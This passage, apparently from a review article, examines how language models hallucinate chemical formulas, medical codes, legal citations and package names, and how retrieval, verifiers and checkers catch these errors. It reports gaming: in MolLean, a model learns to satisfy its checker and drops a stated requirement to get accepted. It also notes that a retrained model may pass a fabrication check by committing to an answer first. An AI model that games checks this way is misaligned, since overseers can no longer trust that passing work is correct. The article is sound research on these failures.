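DRAGIN searched more than once per question with no gain. FLARE helped but used more than nine times as many tokens as QuCo-RAG, and Min and colleagues attribute this to FLARE's oversensitivity to biomedical terms. ChemAU could have the same weakness. If a general model gives every rare chemical name a low probability at first, a gate triggered by low probabilities will flag correct names along with wrong ones.

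QuCo-RAG decides when to retrieve by using word counts from the model's training text rather than the model's own probabilities. Before the model answers, it retrieves passages if the names in the question appear fewer than 1,000 times on average in that text. After each sentence, it checks whether the two things the sentence connects ever appear there within 1,000 tokens of each other. If they don't, it searches again and the model rewrites the sentence. On general questions about the rarest entities, QuCo-RAG beat answering without retrieval by 10–17 points, while FLARE and DRAGIN did no better than never retrieving.

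The first check fits the evidence that models make most of their formula errors on rare compounds, and it would probably flag "yellow prussiate of potash". The second check is less suited to chemistry. Old handbooks discuss the yellow and red prussiates together, so "yellow prussiate of potash" very likely appears near "potassium ferricyanide", and the wrong answer would pass. QuCo-RAG also matches exact wording, so a correct statement that uses an unusual synonym could trigger a needless search. On PubMedQA, it averaged 0.93 searches per question, which is close to always searching once. Min and colleagues' results for that test don't include a rule that always searches once, so the benefit of choosing when to search is unclear.

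### Calling in a stronger model

Some systems consult a larger general model instead of documents or a specialist. In *TRIM* (2026), a smaller model proposes each step, and a router either accepts it or has the larger model rewrite it. This resembles ChemAU, except that the larger model replaces the step instead of supplying facts for the original model to use. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) uses confidence in the current step to choose which model writes the next one. This avoids rewriting, but any doubtful step after the first stays in place, so if the smaller model misidentified a compound in step 2, the larger model would start step 3 from the wrong compound.

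*GlimpRouter* (2026) reduces computation further by checking only the first token of each step. If the small model's probabilities for that token are widely spread, the large model writes the step. This avoids generating full steps that are then discarded, but the first word of a sentence may not indicate anything about the chemistry. In the invented answer "The salt is potassium ferricyanide", the model gave "The" a probability of 90%, and its probabilities spread out only at "ferri".

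*Rethinking Stepwise Model Routing* (2026) addresses a related problem in answering questions about tables. It averages uncertainty separately for tokens that come from the table and for the ordinary words around them. A chemical version could score names and formulas separately from the rest of the sentence. Unlike ChemAU's score, it wouldn't react to a harmless but unusual word, although averaging could still dilute the uncertainty of one doubtful piece of a long name.

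Scoring each step separately may not be enough. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) argues that the decision to call a stronger model should also depend on the steps so far and on how much the call would help later. It trains a router to make these decisions in sequence. This could matter in the prussiate answer, where correcting the formula in step 1 fixes everything after it. A stronger model that took over at step 3 would probably still divide 80 by the wrong molar mass, even if it did the arithmetic correctly.

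ChemAU's position term crudely gives early steps extra weight, and position may account for much of what a gate achieves. Lin and colleagues found that four models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success on tasks of up to 50 steps better than a baseline that used only the step number. A similar test for ChemAU would compare it with a rule that ignores token probabilities and always sends the first step or two to the chemistry model. On the prussiate question, that rule would check the compound's identity even if the general model had given "ferricyanide" a probability of 1.

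## Can outside checks catch what the model's uncertainty misses?

If a model names the wrong compound with a probability of 1 every time, its own uncertainty can't reveal the mistake, but checking the answer against a database can, because that check doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Polat and colleagues built a verifier that works this way and tested it on the same stored answers as the sampling methods described earlier. It caught 92% of the wrong molecular formulas, while disagreement between samples caught 85%. Sampling therefore missed 15 of every 100 wrong formulas, and the verifier must have caught at least 7 of those 15, because it missed only 8 of the 100. For formation energies, the verifier caught 31% of the errors and sampling caught 67%.

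### From claim to correction

Suppose a model writes that ampicillin has the formula C₁₆H₂₁N₃O₄S, which has two hydrogen atoms too many. The verifier deals with the claim in up to six steps:

1. **Extract the claim.** A program uses fixed text patterns to find formulas, SMILES strings, space groups and numbers with units. It pairs each one with the nearest compound name.
2. **Check the syntax.** The program tests whether the formula or string is well formed. This one is.
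3. **Look up the identity.** PubChem lists ampicillin as C₁₆H₁₉N₃O₄S, so the verifier flags the claim. For a crystal, it compares the space group of the named form.
4. **Compare tabulated properties.** This step is for numbers. The verifier checks a formation energy against the Materials Project, a database of computed properties, and allows for a set tolerance.
5. **Feed back the reference value.** The model receives the correct formula and a direct request to fix its answer.
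6. **Regenerate.** The model rewrites only the flagged claim.

The verifier starts with the checks that need the least computation and stops when one settles the claim. Syntax checks settled 41% of the checkable claims, identity lookups 49%, and comparisons with tabulated values 10%. The verifier can run a quantum-mechanical calculation as a last resort, but no claim in the test needed one.

The first step could miss the prussiate error. If a model writes "yellow prussiate of potash is potassium ferricyanide, K₃[Fe(CN)₆]", the name nearest the formula is potassium ferricyanide, and the formula is correct for that compound. To catch the error, the program would have to pair the formula with the old trade name and find that name in PubChem.

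### What the verifier achieved

Four models answered 528 prompts about molecules and crystals under several conditions. The researchers fixed the prompts, reference answers and verifier before grading. For molecular formulas, the verifier cut the share of wrong answers among those the models committed to from 22% to 4%. Nearly all of the gain came from two models. Qwen3-235B fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek v4 Pro from 20% to 2%, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 10% to 8% and GPT-5.5 had almost no errors to fix.

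Polat and colleagues report that this took 3.2 times fewer retrievals than looking up facts for every prompt, because the verifier flagged only about 32 in every 100 formula answers. They counted a retrieval only when a model received a reference value. The number of database queries falls by much less, because the verifier has to consult the PubChem record to find out whether a formula is wrong. Correction also requires the model to generate extra text. The researchers put the total cost of generating text in the test at $46 with the verifier, compared with $26 when facts were retrieved for every prompt.

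The comparison with retrieval depends on how the model receives the facts. The table shows the results for formulas. In the last column, a missing answer counts as a failure, and the first and last entries are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Wrong, among definite answers | No readable answer | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 22% | 20–22% | About 38% |
| Verifier | 4% | 22% | 25% |
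| Reference facts in every prompt | 0.3% | 42% | 43% |
| Live PubChem lookup for every prompt | 0.2% | 5% | About 5% |

The paper emphasises that the verifier beat the third method, but most of the third method's answers counted as missing contained the correct formula in a form that the extraction program couldn't link to the compound. The live lookup did far better than the verifier. PubChem had a correct record for all 141 compounds, and when a source is that reliable and easy to query, there is little reason to wait for an error before using it.

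Live lookup worked poorly for crystals. It found a record for only 27 of the 127 crystals in the space-group questions, and sometimes the record was for the wrong form. For example, a search by formula for rutile, one of several crystal forms of titanium dioxide, returned a different form. The verifier did better on crystals because its references matched the named form.

### Why detection limits the gain

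Polat and colleagues derive an equation for the error rate after correction. At the start, a share e₀ of the claims is wrong. The verifier flags a share r_d of these wrong claims (its recall), and the model repairs a share r_p of the flagged claims. The share of all claims that were wrong at the start and stay wrong is therefore e₀(1 − r_d·r_p).

Correction can also do damage. The verifier mistakenly flags a share φ of the correct claims, and a share ρ of those become wrong when the model rewrites them. This adds (1 − e₀)φρ, so the final error rate is

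e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d·r_p) + (1 − e₀)φρ.

For molecular formulas, e₀ was 0.22, r_d was 0.82 and r_p was 0.97. If the damage is small enough to ignore,

e₁ = 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. In a set of 1,000 formulas, 220 would be wrong at the start. The verifier would flag about 180 of them and the model would repair about 175, leaving 45.

Recall here is 82%, lower than the 92% on stored answers. During correction, the model writes a new answer and may not state the wrong formula in a form the verifier can read.

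Catching more errors would help far more than repairing them better. If models repaired every flagged error instead of 97% of them (r_p), the final error rate would fall only from 4.5% to 4.0%. If the verifier flagged every error instead of 82% of them (r_d), the rate would fall to 0.7%. Models repaired 80–97% of flagged errors, depending on the kind of claim, but the share of errors the verifier flagged ranged from 19% to 94%. It was lowest, at 19%, for formation energies. Models initially got 31% of these wrong, and about 25% would still be wrong even if they repaired every flagged value. Qwen3-235B got 59% of its formation energies wrong, and the verifier caught none of the 57 errors it could have flagged.

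Higher recall helps only if the detector also supplies the right value. A second stage, added after the database check, used disagreement between samples to flag formation energies the check had passed. Recall rose to 94–95%, but the error rate didn't fall. This stage gave the model only a warning that its value was doubtful, and just 46% of the values it rewrote were correct.

The equation assumes that claims stay the same unless the verifier flags them, which doesn't hold for formation energies. At 19% recall, the verifier flagged about 22 of roughly 115 wrong values. Yet 45 values changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so at least 23 of the improvements must have had another cause. The study compared a single uncorrected answer with the majority result of three corrected runs, and voting alone can improve values that vary from run to run. The measured fall in error from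 31% to 24% therefore probably overstates the verifier's effect. The problem is small for formulas, because correction fixed 86 answers and broke only six.

### When the checker misreads a correct answer

Formatting caused some of the verifier's failures. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model in an additional test, got half of its formulas wrong, and the verifier caught almost none of the errors. The model wrote its formulas with typographic subscripts, which the extraction program couldn't read. A short conversion rule would fix this, but the researchers had committed to leaving the program unchanged. The problem doesn't explain the fall in error in the main result, because unreadable subscripts were equally common with and without correction, at about 24%.

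The band-gap comparison described earlier had the opposite problem, because 107 of the 116 answers it flagged as errors were correct. When the researchers accepted either an experimental or a computed figure, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero. A verifier that used only the computed figures would have prompted the models to replace correct measurements with numbers that were too low. For formation energies, computed and measured values differ by only 0.11 electronvolts per atom on average, and accepting either figure changed only nine answers from wrong to correct.

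### Correct formulas, wrong final answers

To see whether better formulas lead to better answers, Polat and colleagues wrote 52 tasks that depend on a checkable fact. The model had to calculate a molar mass in 26 of them, and choose the heavier of two compounds or the more stable form of a material in the rest.

The models got 83% of the final answers right without help and 80% with the verifier, a difference that could easily be chance. This is partly because only 9% of the original answers were wrong due to an incorrect formula or energy, so the verifier had little to correct. It raised flags in 58% of cases, but in an audit of 205 flags, 203 concerned side remarks that didn't affect the answer. It fixed 28% of the answers that a wrong fact had made incorrect, but the rewriting made 8% of the correct answers wrong.

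The researchers then extended the check to the final quantity. A program computed the answer, such as the molar mass, from the verified data and gave it to the model if the model's own answer differed. Accuracy rose to 90%. Qwen3-235B improved from 73% to 100%, while the other three models rose or fell by two to four points.

In the prussiate example, this would mean checking the 0.217 moles as well as the formula. But the program must identify which calculation the question requires. That was easy with three fixed types of task, and for those a user could use the program's answer instead of the model's. It is much harder with a free-form question, such as one about the yield of a five-step synthesis.

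### Asking the model to check itself

Polat and colleagues also had the models criticise and revise their own answers without tools. The error rate for formulas changed by at most one percentage point. The rate for formation energies rose from 31% to 38%, because the models made 55 correct values wrong and fixed only 35 wrong ones. A more elaborate method, Chain-of-Verification, has the model write questions about its own claims, answer them separately and then revise. It lowered the error rate for formulas only from 21.7% to 18.8%.

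Some of the apparent damage to formation energies may come from an extraction error. The extraction program misreads a typographic minus sign, which appeared in about a quarter of the Chain-of-Verification answers. With that corrected, Chain-of-Verification had an error rate of 29.5%, slightly below the unaided model's 31.3%. The researchers didn't publish a corrected figure for simple self-critique, so it may have been useless rather than harmful. Either way, a model that never learned the formula of lenacapavir can't correct it by checking its own answer.

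The verifier also gives each answer a trust score as a measure of confidence. The score is the share of the answer's checked claims that pass, so an answer with three passes out of four scores 0.75. On the same 958 answers, its calibration error was 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence. A standard statistical adjustment reduced the trust score's error to 0.060 on a separate set. The score takes only a few values, because most answers contain few checkable claims. It also has an advantage over the models' stated confidence, because the researchers graded the answers with the same databases the verifier uses.

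### Other kinds of checker

Each kind of checker compares a claim with something different, and so misses different errors.

| Checker | Compares the claim with | Example of an error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structure matching, as in RDKit | The molecule in a SMILES string | A true description of the wrong molecule |
| Name-to-structure parser | The structure that a systematic name encodes | A trade name linked to the wrong compound |
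| Judge model | Another language model's knowledge | A mistake that both models make |
| Process reward model | Learned judgements of which steps are good | A false step that doesn't affect the answer |
| Mol-Hallu | A reference description of the molecule | An error that is also in the reference |

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answer. Polat and colleagues tested a leading reasoning model as a judge, without tools, on the same claims they gave their verifier.

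| Claim | Verifier: precision | Verifier: recall | Judge: precision | Judge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 51% | 92% | 86% | 71% |
| Formation energy | 55% | 31% | 53% | 53% |
| Space group | 20% | 69% | 67% | 38% |

The verifier found more of the wrong formulas than the judge did, but about half of its flags were false alarms, which is surprising for a database lookup. It may have paired formulas with the wrong names or flagged side remarks in answers whose main formula was right. The judge's flags were much more reliable for formulas and space groups, and it also found more of the errors in formation energies. A false alarm from the verifier usually does little harm, because the model receives the correct formula and repeats it. A judge has no reference record to pass on, so its flags, like those from sampling, don't give the model the correct answer.

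*From Answers to States* avoids judges because they can accept an explanation that is fluent but chemically invalid. Its benchmark makes models fill in a template, then checks each field with fixed rules. In one case, Qwen3.5 Plus predicted the right product of a reaction but gave the wrong reaction type in its second step. Some rules, such as counting rings or balancing charges, need no reference. Others compare the model's steps with a reference solution that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7 wrote after seeing the correct answer. Experts audited 300 of these solutions, but a model that takes different but correct steps could still fail such a check.

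### Checking structures and names

RDKit can test a statement such as "this molecule contains a hydroxyl group" against the molecule's structure. Cook and Masala (2026), in *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, combined this test with a grammar checker and a comparison with DrugBank, a database of medicines. They ran these checks on three models' descriptions of 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds. For acetic acid, a Llama model's description had perfect grammar but misidentified the compound as formaldehyde. TxGemma, a model for drug research, named it correctly but got a lower grammar score.

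To allow for spelling variants, the structure check accepts a functional group's name if it differs from a known name by up to three letters. This could match a claim to the wrong group, because "amine" and "amide" differ by one letter, and "sulfonate" can be turned into "sulfonamide" with three changes. The DrugBank check, by contrast, is too strict, because it flags correct terms that the database doesn't contain.

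A name-to-structure parser such as OPSIN applies the naming rules to a systematic name and returns the structure. Polat and colleagues suggest adding OPSIN to their verifier, which would let it check many names it can't process now. The parser could turn "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid" into the structure of aspirin, and RDKit could then count the atoms. The verifier would still need a dictionary for old names such as "yellow prussiate of potash".

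*How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (2025) introduced Mol-Hallu, a score that compares the scientific terms in a model's description with those in a reference description. Ordinary measures of text similarity give a high score to a sentence that copies the reference but gets one chemical term wrong, because most of the words match. Mol-Hallu gives such a sentence a lower score. It requires a reliable reference description, so it is better suited to benchmarks than to new questions.

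### Reasoning that passes every check

*MolLean* (Li and Bian, 2026) checks the whole construction of a molecule instead of separate claims. The model writes its reasoning as a series of operations, such as adding an atom or breaking a bond. A program written largely in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, accepts or rejects each operation. In one example, the model tried to attach a new group to a carbon atom before removing the chlorine already there. That would have given the carbon five bonds, so the program rejected the step. The model then made both changes at once and reached the right product.

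With up to eight revisions, Qwen3.6-27B predicted 62.8% of reaction products correctly, compared with 35.0% when it reasoned in ordinary text. Its accuracy at writing molecules from descriptions also rose, from 18.1% to 33.1%. But 79.0% of its constructions for that task passed every check, so most of those that passed led to the wrong molecule. The checking program can confirm that each operation is chemically possible and that the molecule has the features the model specified, but not that the model interpreted the description correctly.

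Repeated checking can even make an answer worse. In one case, the model first proposed the correct salt, but the program rejected it because the salt's two ions are not joined by a bond. The model then removed the chloride ion and its own requirement that the molecule contain chlorine, and the program accepted the result. On retrosynthesis, the model mostly learned from the feedback how to satisfy the program. Raising the limit from two revisions to eight increased the share of accepted constructions from 57.4% to 88.2%, but accuracy rose only from 20.4% to 20.8%.

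### Scoring steps by where they lead

A process reward model is a language model trained to score the steps of a reasoning chain. *ScalePRM* (2025) contrasts it with an outcome reward model, which scores only the final answer. Researchers first developed process reward models mainly for mathematics, where people or programs had to label many steps.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a way to produce the labels automatically. A model continues the reasoning several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. For example, if a model continues the prussiate calculation ten times after writing the wrong formula and never reaches 0.217 moles, that step scores 0. If nine of ten continuations reach the answer after the correct formula, that step scores 0.9.

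This measures whether a step is useful, which isn't always whether it is true. If the question asks what half of the moles weigh, the answer is 40 grams with either formula, so the wrong formula would score as well as the right one. The invented functional groups in Chem-R's reasoning are a similar problem, because they often appear in chains that end in the correct molecule. A process reward model trained on such scores could learn to score these invented groups highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that badly specified rewards for individual steps are easier for a model to exploit than rewards for the final answer.

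### When the answer key is wrong

All these checkers and tests depend on reference data, which contain errors too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) divides the faults in test questions into three types: ambiguity, wrong answer keys and grading faults. The prussiate question is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the salt contains water, and the unreadable subscripts are a grading fault.

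Wrong answer keys are a particular problem in the hardest exams. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 expert questions and rejected candidates that leading models could already answer. This kind of filter lets wrong keys through, because a model's correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

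FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with human experts and its own AI system. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% had answers that the published literature contradicts or shows to be misleading. The exam's reviewers had only a few minutes per question and didn't have to check the answers fully. The organisers later checked a health-focused subset and found a rate of 18%, or 25% under a stricter rule. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports similar problems in physics, with wrong or unphysical answers in 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions.

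Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, and many uncertain questions may be fine, so these counts don't mean that almost three-quarters of the answers were wrong. In one revised chemistry question, incorrect molecular masses had made the stated total for a protein and its attached lipids impossible to reach.

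Errors in the exam can make correct answers look like hallucinations. On questions where Zhai and colleagues had corrected the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Its calibration error on the same questions fell from 63 to 28 points, so the exam's errors accounted for much of its apparent overconfidence. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because the researchers used answers from leading models to help find and repair faulty questions, which could have biased some of the corrected answer keys towards the answers such models give.

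Verifiers have the same problem. Polat and colleagues used PubChem and the Materials Project both to correct the models' answers and to grade them, so if a record is wrong, changing a correct answer to match it counts as a repair. PubChem is probably reliable for the formulas of approved drugs. The risk is greater for measured properties, where the right value can depend on temperature, crystal form or measurement method.

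### Using a checker in training

A checker can also change how a model reasons in the first place. Li and colleagues took Chem-R, whose earlier training had rewarded it for correct answers, and trained it further with their program for finding fabricated claims. The new reward was

r = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer (only if the reasoning has no fabricated claims) + 0.4 × (1 − H/100) + 0.2 × g,

where H is the overall hallucination score described earlier and g rewards the model for naming functional groups that really are present. Without g, the model could avoid fabrication by making no claims at all.

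The table compares two invented responses to a caption task. Both give the correct molecule in the right format and name three real functional groups, but the second also mentions one that doesn't exist.

| Part of the reward | No fabricated group | One fabricated group |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correct answer | 0.40 | 0 |
| Low hallucination score | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Real groups named | 0.24 | 0.18 |
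| Total | 1.14 | 0.66 |

One invented group costs the model more than 40% of its reward.

The retrained model, Chem-R-Faithful, fabricated 4.3% of its claims, down from 22.6%, and its answers were about as accurate as before. Training used 80,000 examples and 106 hours of processor time on specialised chips, which is modest by current standards. The researchers trained only one model, once, and call the result a proof of concept.

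The model may be passing the check by choosing an answer first and then explaining it. The share of responses in which it wrote the complete final molecule inside its reasoning rose from 14% to 22%. Once a model has written down a structure, it can pass the check by describing the groups in that structure, even if the structure is wrong.

The answers also came to depend more on the drafts. Replacing a SMILES draft in the reasoning with a wrong structure made 31.9% of Chem-R-Faithful's correct answers wrong, compared with 11.4% for Chem-R. The effect was just as large when the draft was only part of the molecule, so copying a finished answer doesn't explain it. This dependence makes the written reasoning a better guide to what the model is doing, but it also makes a mistake in a draft more likely to reach the final answer.

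Li and colleagues used the same program to train the model and to measure the improvement. The model could therefore have learned to phrase false claims in ways that the program's word list doesn't cover, and the 4.3% figure would not include them. Chemists could estimate how many fabricated claims remain by reading a sample of the new model's reasoning without using the program.

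## Do the same causes and detectors apply in medicine, law and other technical fields?

A database check suits chemical formulas because PubChem covers most compounds people ask about, and a formula either matches the record or doesn't. Other fields may lack such a database, and their errors may come from a different mix of missing facts, misread notation and misapplied rules. The model's own uncertainty may also predict errors better or worse than it does in chemistry.

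### Physical constants and half-lives

Polat and colleagues' first test of their verifier outside chemistry used 35 physical constants, such as the charge of the electron. The verifier seemed to raise accuracy from 84% to 99%. But when the researchers checked the flagged answers line by line, they found that about 23 of the roughly 29 apparent errors were correct values. The models had written them in scientific notation, and the extraction program had dropped the exponents. With the program fixed, accuracy was about the same without the verifier (95.0%) as with it (95.7%).

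The models already gave correct values for nearly all these constants. Some of the remaining errors look more like slips than missing facts, such as Qwen3-235B leaving the factor of 10⁻⁸ off the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got every constant right unaided and did slightly worse with the verifier, because false alarms led them to rewrite correct answers. One source of false alarms was the Sackur–Tetrode constant, which has different values at two standard pressures. The verifier's reference followed the older convention, and the drop in accuracy disappeared in a rerun with the reference corrected.

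The verifier had more room to improve answers about half-lives, and raised accuracy from 81% to 91% over 63 isotopes. Accuracy rose most for superheavy and exotic isotopes, from 44% to 76%, and by one to four percentage points for the better-known groups. Among definite answers, the share of wrong half-lives fell from 11.3% to zero, so the remaining failures were missing or unreadable answers. As with formulas, though, the researchers used the same reference data to correct the answers and to grade them.

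The strongest models also benefited, though they had hardly benefited on chemical formulas. GPT-5.5 rose from 82% to 93% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 88% to 99%, but Polat and colleagues call these two gains suggestive because they ran many significance tests. This matches the pattern for rare compounds, where a lookup helps if the model lacks the fact and a table contains it. The researchers report sampling tests only for molecules and crystals, so it is unclear whether wrong half-lives vary from sample to sample as wrong formulas do.

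### Medical codes

Hospitals record diagnoses and findings as codes, which a reader mostly has to look up, as with old trade names. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) counts 74,719 codes in ICD-10-CM, the American version of the international classification of diseases, and finds no pattern that would let a person work out a code without the manual.

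Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, ran a similar test with SNOMED CT, a more detailed clinical vocabulary that gives each concept a number. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to code hospital discharge summaries. Without retrieval, 11–19% of the codes the models wrote did not exist in the current American edition. Counting each distinct code once raises the range to 19–55%, because the models repeated common real codes many times but wrote most invented ones only once or twice.

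Missing facts probably explain much of this, but the evidence is indirect. Concepts that are rare in hospital notes were barely more likely to get an invented code (a correlation of −0.04). The worst phrases were everyday blood-test abbreviations, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. This may still fit the link between rarity and error, because a model learns a code from text that prints it beside the term, and hospital notes may mention MCV constantly without giving its code.

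GPT-5.2 also sometimes answered in the wrong coding system. For MCV, it sometimes gave 787-2, which is a correct code in LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. At other times it gave the LOINC code for tumour size. A further 3–5% of the models' distinct codes were real but retired.

Software can catch most of the invented codes without a database. The last digit of every SNOMED CT code is a checksum, which a program can recalculate from the other digits. Born and colleagues' tables imply that 96–99% of the distinct invented codes broke a formatting rule, usually the checksum rule, although the paper's conclusion puts the share at about a third.

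Checking that a code exists doesn't show that it fits the patient. When the researchers had the models choose from the five closest matches in a search, invented codes fell to at most one per model. But only 16–20% of the choices were correct, compared with 68–72% when the models named the phrases and codes from memory. The search ranked official concept names by similarity, which may work badly for short abbreviations, and the researchers didn't tune it. They also work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used that system to revise the answer key. This makes the accuracy figures less reliable but doesn't affect the count of invented codes.

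Search worked better in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), which used a smaller coding system for primary care. With relevant search results in the prompt, most models wrote almost no invalid codes, and 28 of 33 scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) distinguishes nonexistent codes from valid codes for a disease the patient doesn't have. Checking the codebook rules out only the first kind of error, and even a perfect search would leave the second.

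### Clinical answers

Free-text medical advice is harder to check than a code. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models exam-style questions based on published medical guidelines, with two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A judge model then searched for the source, read it and decided whether it supported the claim. The paper ran similar tests on legal questions and research papers. For programming, it counted responses that contained any invented package, function or argument.

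| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking: alone → with web search | Claude Opus 4.5: alone → with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 74% → 49% | 86% → 29% |
| Research papers | 75% → 53% | 84% → 30% |
| Legal cases | 34% → 36% | 45% → 33% |
| Programming (share of responses) | 32% → 16% | 26% → 29% |

In the medical test, a claim failed if the source didn't exist or didn't contain it, so the three-quarters that failed weren't necessarily false. A true statement about a drug, for example, failed if the model cited the wrong guideline. The judge agreed with human readers on 88% of decisions about content, in a check that covered only ten answers about research papers. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

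In every field with citations, claims that the cited source didn't support were much more common than bad references. On research papers, web search cut GPT-5.2's bad references from 28% to 6%, but the share of unsupported claims fell only from 74% to 52%. With search, the model usually found a real document but often described it wrongly.

Strict grading can also count sound medical reasoning as an error. If a patient's notes list metformin and high blood sugar, a doctor may reasonably infer diabetes even if nobody wrote the word. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites studies reporting hallucination rates of 15–35% for generated clinical notes, but argues that such studies typically don't allow for this kind of inference.

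Medical models can misread their input, just as chemistry models can misread a SMILES string, and this is easiest to see with images. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test on chest X-rays, a judge model rated at least one error as having direct clinical impact in 36% to 80% of outputs, depending on the model tested.

The best evidence on uncertainty in medicine is still the exam study by She and colleagues. The model's confidence predicted well whether its answers were correct on the two broader exams, but it was useless on the specialist exam.

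### Law

Legal research tools commonly use retrieval from a collection of cases or statutes. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a preregistered evaluation published by Magesh and colleagues in 2025 found hallucinations on 17–33% of queries to commercial tools, though vendors had advertised some of the tools as hallucination-free. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives a rate of 43% for GPT-4 from the same evaluation, so retrieval helped but left many errors.

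Later tests still find many errors. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested two search methods with four language models on 317 questions about the EU's data-protection law and a civil code in French. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%. The 8%, for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, is doubtful because a stricter count, which includes only claims that the evidence contradicts, gave 17% for the same system. The stricter count should never be higher than the broader one.

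When a model cites cases from memory, the simplest error is citing one that doesn't exist. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT. Early GPT-3.5 models invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.2% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to verify.

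A mismatched citation is much like the prussiate error. One model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The reference is real, but it leads to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Even a correct citation can fail to support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether an authority supports a proposition depends on conditions including jurisdiction, date, type of proceeding and the status of the source. A ruling from Ohio doesn't bind a court in Texas, a later decision may have overturned it, and a dissent isn't the court's holding. Sometimes the case doesn't discuss the point at all. In a Pennsylvania defamation suit, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about identifying the exact defamatory words. The case exists, but Liu and colleagues found no such rule in it.

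A public tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. These errors resemble misapplied rules more than missing facts, and a lookup that only confirms the case exists won't catch them.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI agents, which can search and read documents over many steps, could find errors planted in legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.8 found 63%, and 76% of its flags were right. GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Half of the brief excerpts contained planted errors, so a smaller share of flags would probably be right on ordinary filings, which have fewer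 mistakes.

Incomplete records also cause false alarms. CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, had no match for 132 of the correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Commercial databases are more complete, but people who represent themselves in court often can't afford them.

Demir tested whether a model's uncertainty shows when no suitable authority is available. Each question gave a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five holdings the court had attributed to a cited case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right response was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38–86% of those questions. They were mostly inexpensive models on their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger ones might make this mistake less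 often.

Four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in 30–61% of the same questions. The probability they gave to "none" was a fairly good signal, with AUROCs of 0.73–0.89. The most cautious decision model also rejected 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed, and leaving the other questions to a person, halved its wrong citations. All these figures come from case-law questions with a fixed list of options, so they don't show whether uncertainty detects errors better or worse in law than on general questions.

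### Software

Programmers install ready-made packages of code by name, mainly from the public registries PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and upload malware for the next person who follows the model's advice. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to five models and checked the names they suggested against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. An earlier study of 2024 models found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

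All five models had 104 invented package names in common. These make up under 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half are one character away from a real package name. Churilov suggests that the models learned informal names from the same tutorials, or extended a naming convention too far. The second explanation would make these errors misapplied rules. Fan and colleagues give an example of the same kind of error, the nonexistent function `pandas.read_jsonl`, which resembles the real `read_json`.

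A package can also have two names. Python programmers write `import cv2` to use the package that the registry lists as `opencv-python`. Churilov's earlier count treated many such imports as hallucinations, and correcting this removed 26 names from the list that all the models shared. The checker had marked correct answers as wrong, as happened with typographic subscripts in chemistry.

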